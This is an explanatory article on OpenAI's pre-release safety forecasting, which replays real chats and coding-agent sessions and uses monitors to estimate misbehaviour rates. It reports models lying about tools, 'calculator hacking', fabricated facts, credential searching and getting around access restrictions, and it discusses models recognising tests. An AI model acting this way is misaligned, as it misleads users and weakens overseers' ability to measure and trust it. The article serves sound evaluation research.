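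OpenAI tests chat models with a simulated user that keeps a difficult conversation going and adapts to the replies. Its system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report published with a model) gives results for seven models. Of these, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of acceptable replies in conversations about mental health (99%) but the lowest in conversations about self-harm (86%). A model that did well on one subject did not always do well on the other, even when the conversations were of similar length.

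### Replaying real conversations before release

Conventional safety tests use prompts written or selected for their difficulty. They can reveal serious weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe an alternative that OpenAI uses. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast of how often the candidate will misbehave after release.

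The conversations serve as unlabelled target data, or the nearest thing available before release, and the checking model supplies the labels. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They scored each forecast by the factor separating it from the rate they later observed:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, for example predicting 10 cases in 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 15. The table gives four of the 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

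| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. The forecast of its rate was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming the previous model's rate would have been off by a factor of about 3.

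Replaying conversations predicted the direction of large changes well. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replayed conversations gave the right direction in 12 of these, and OpenAI's difficult prompts did so in seven. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, replayed conversations were right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

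Assuming that nothing would change was a harder rival to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was closer than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and it was no better on the overall measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. It won on eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more and on three of the other nine. But selecting the behaviours that changed puts the assumption of no change at a disadvantage, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which ones those will be. The researchers had also improved the replay system after GPT-5.4's release, although they fixed the final forecasts before looking at the outcomes. (They corrected some of the comparison figures afterwards.)

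To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the replay system. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been about 2.5. Between these releases, changes in what people asked therefore caused less error than flaws in how the replay system imitated the product.

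Conversations closer to current use still gave lower errors. Repeating the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, so it gives outsiders a rough way to rank models without access to a company's records.

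### Replaying the work of agents

An agent is harder to replay because its next step depends on the files, websites and programs it finds. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the tools' responses. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code, records of earlier responses and read-only access to some services. A judge then mistook the replay for the real session in 49.5% of pairs, up from 11.6% and close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

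OpenAI has since used this method on its employees' coding sessions. It forecast more serious misbehaviour for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and monitoring of internal use found a rise of similar size. The forecast was not fully independent of that use, because some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay system.

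OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on replays of 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's replays and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra more often for searching for credentials.

The card also includes tests that OpenAI built after Astra's training ended, so the model cannot have trained on them. In one test, where an agent meets a warning or an access restriction, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI had changed every stage of Astra's training, and the changes included adding a large and varied set of examples of how to apply its principles. The result fits the idea that varied examples help in new situations, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the other changes.

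### Privacy, new uses and rare failures

People may not expect a company to reuse their conversations for tests. OpenAI sampled chats only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, automatically removed account details and identifying information, and published only totals. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. Because of these exclusions, the forecasts may not hold for business customers if they use the model differently.

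Past conversations cannot contain uses that a new model makes possible. If a release adds a tool for making payments, no earlier conversation shows how people will use it. As with a validation set that has no night images, reweighting the existing data cannot fill the gap. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results within one series of models are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. Using the most recent conversations may help with gradual change.

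A replay can miss rare failures because its sample is too small. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no case of it. Developers still need difficult tests designed to find such failures.

### Can a model tell a replay from real use?

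A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise, and OpenAI states that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replayed chats contain few clues that they are tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed ones and 99% or more of those from conventional tests.

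The results for coding sessions are less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models produced the originals, so some of the difference may reflect how readily Astra mentions tests. However, a judge picked Astra's replay as the real session only 42.6% of the time, so the imitation still had detectable flaws.

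OpenAI also repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had shown signs of suspecting a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes suspicion a less likely explanation for Astra's better record, but the check works only if models write down their suspicions.
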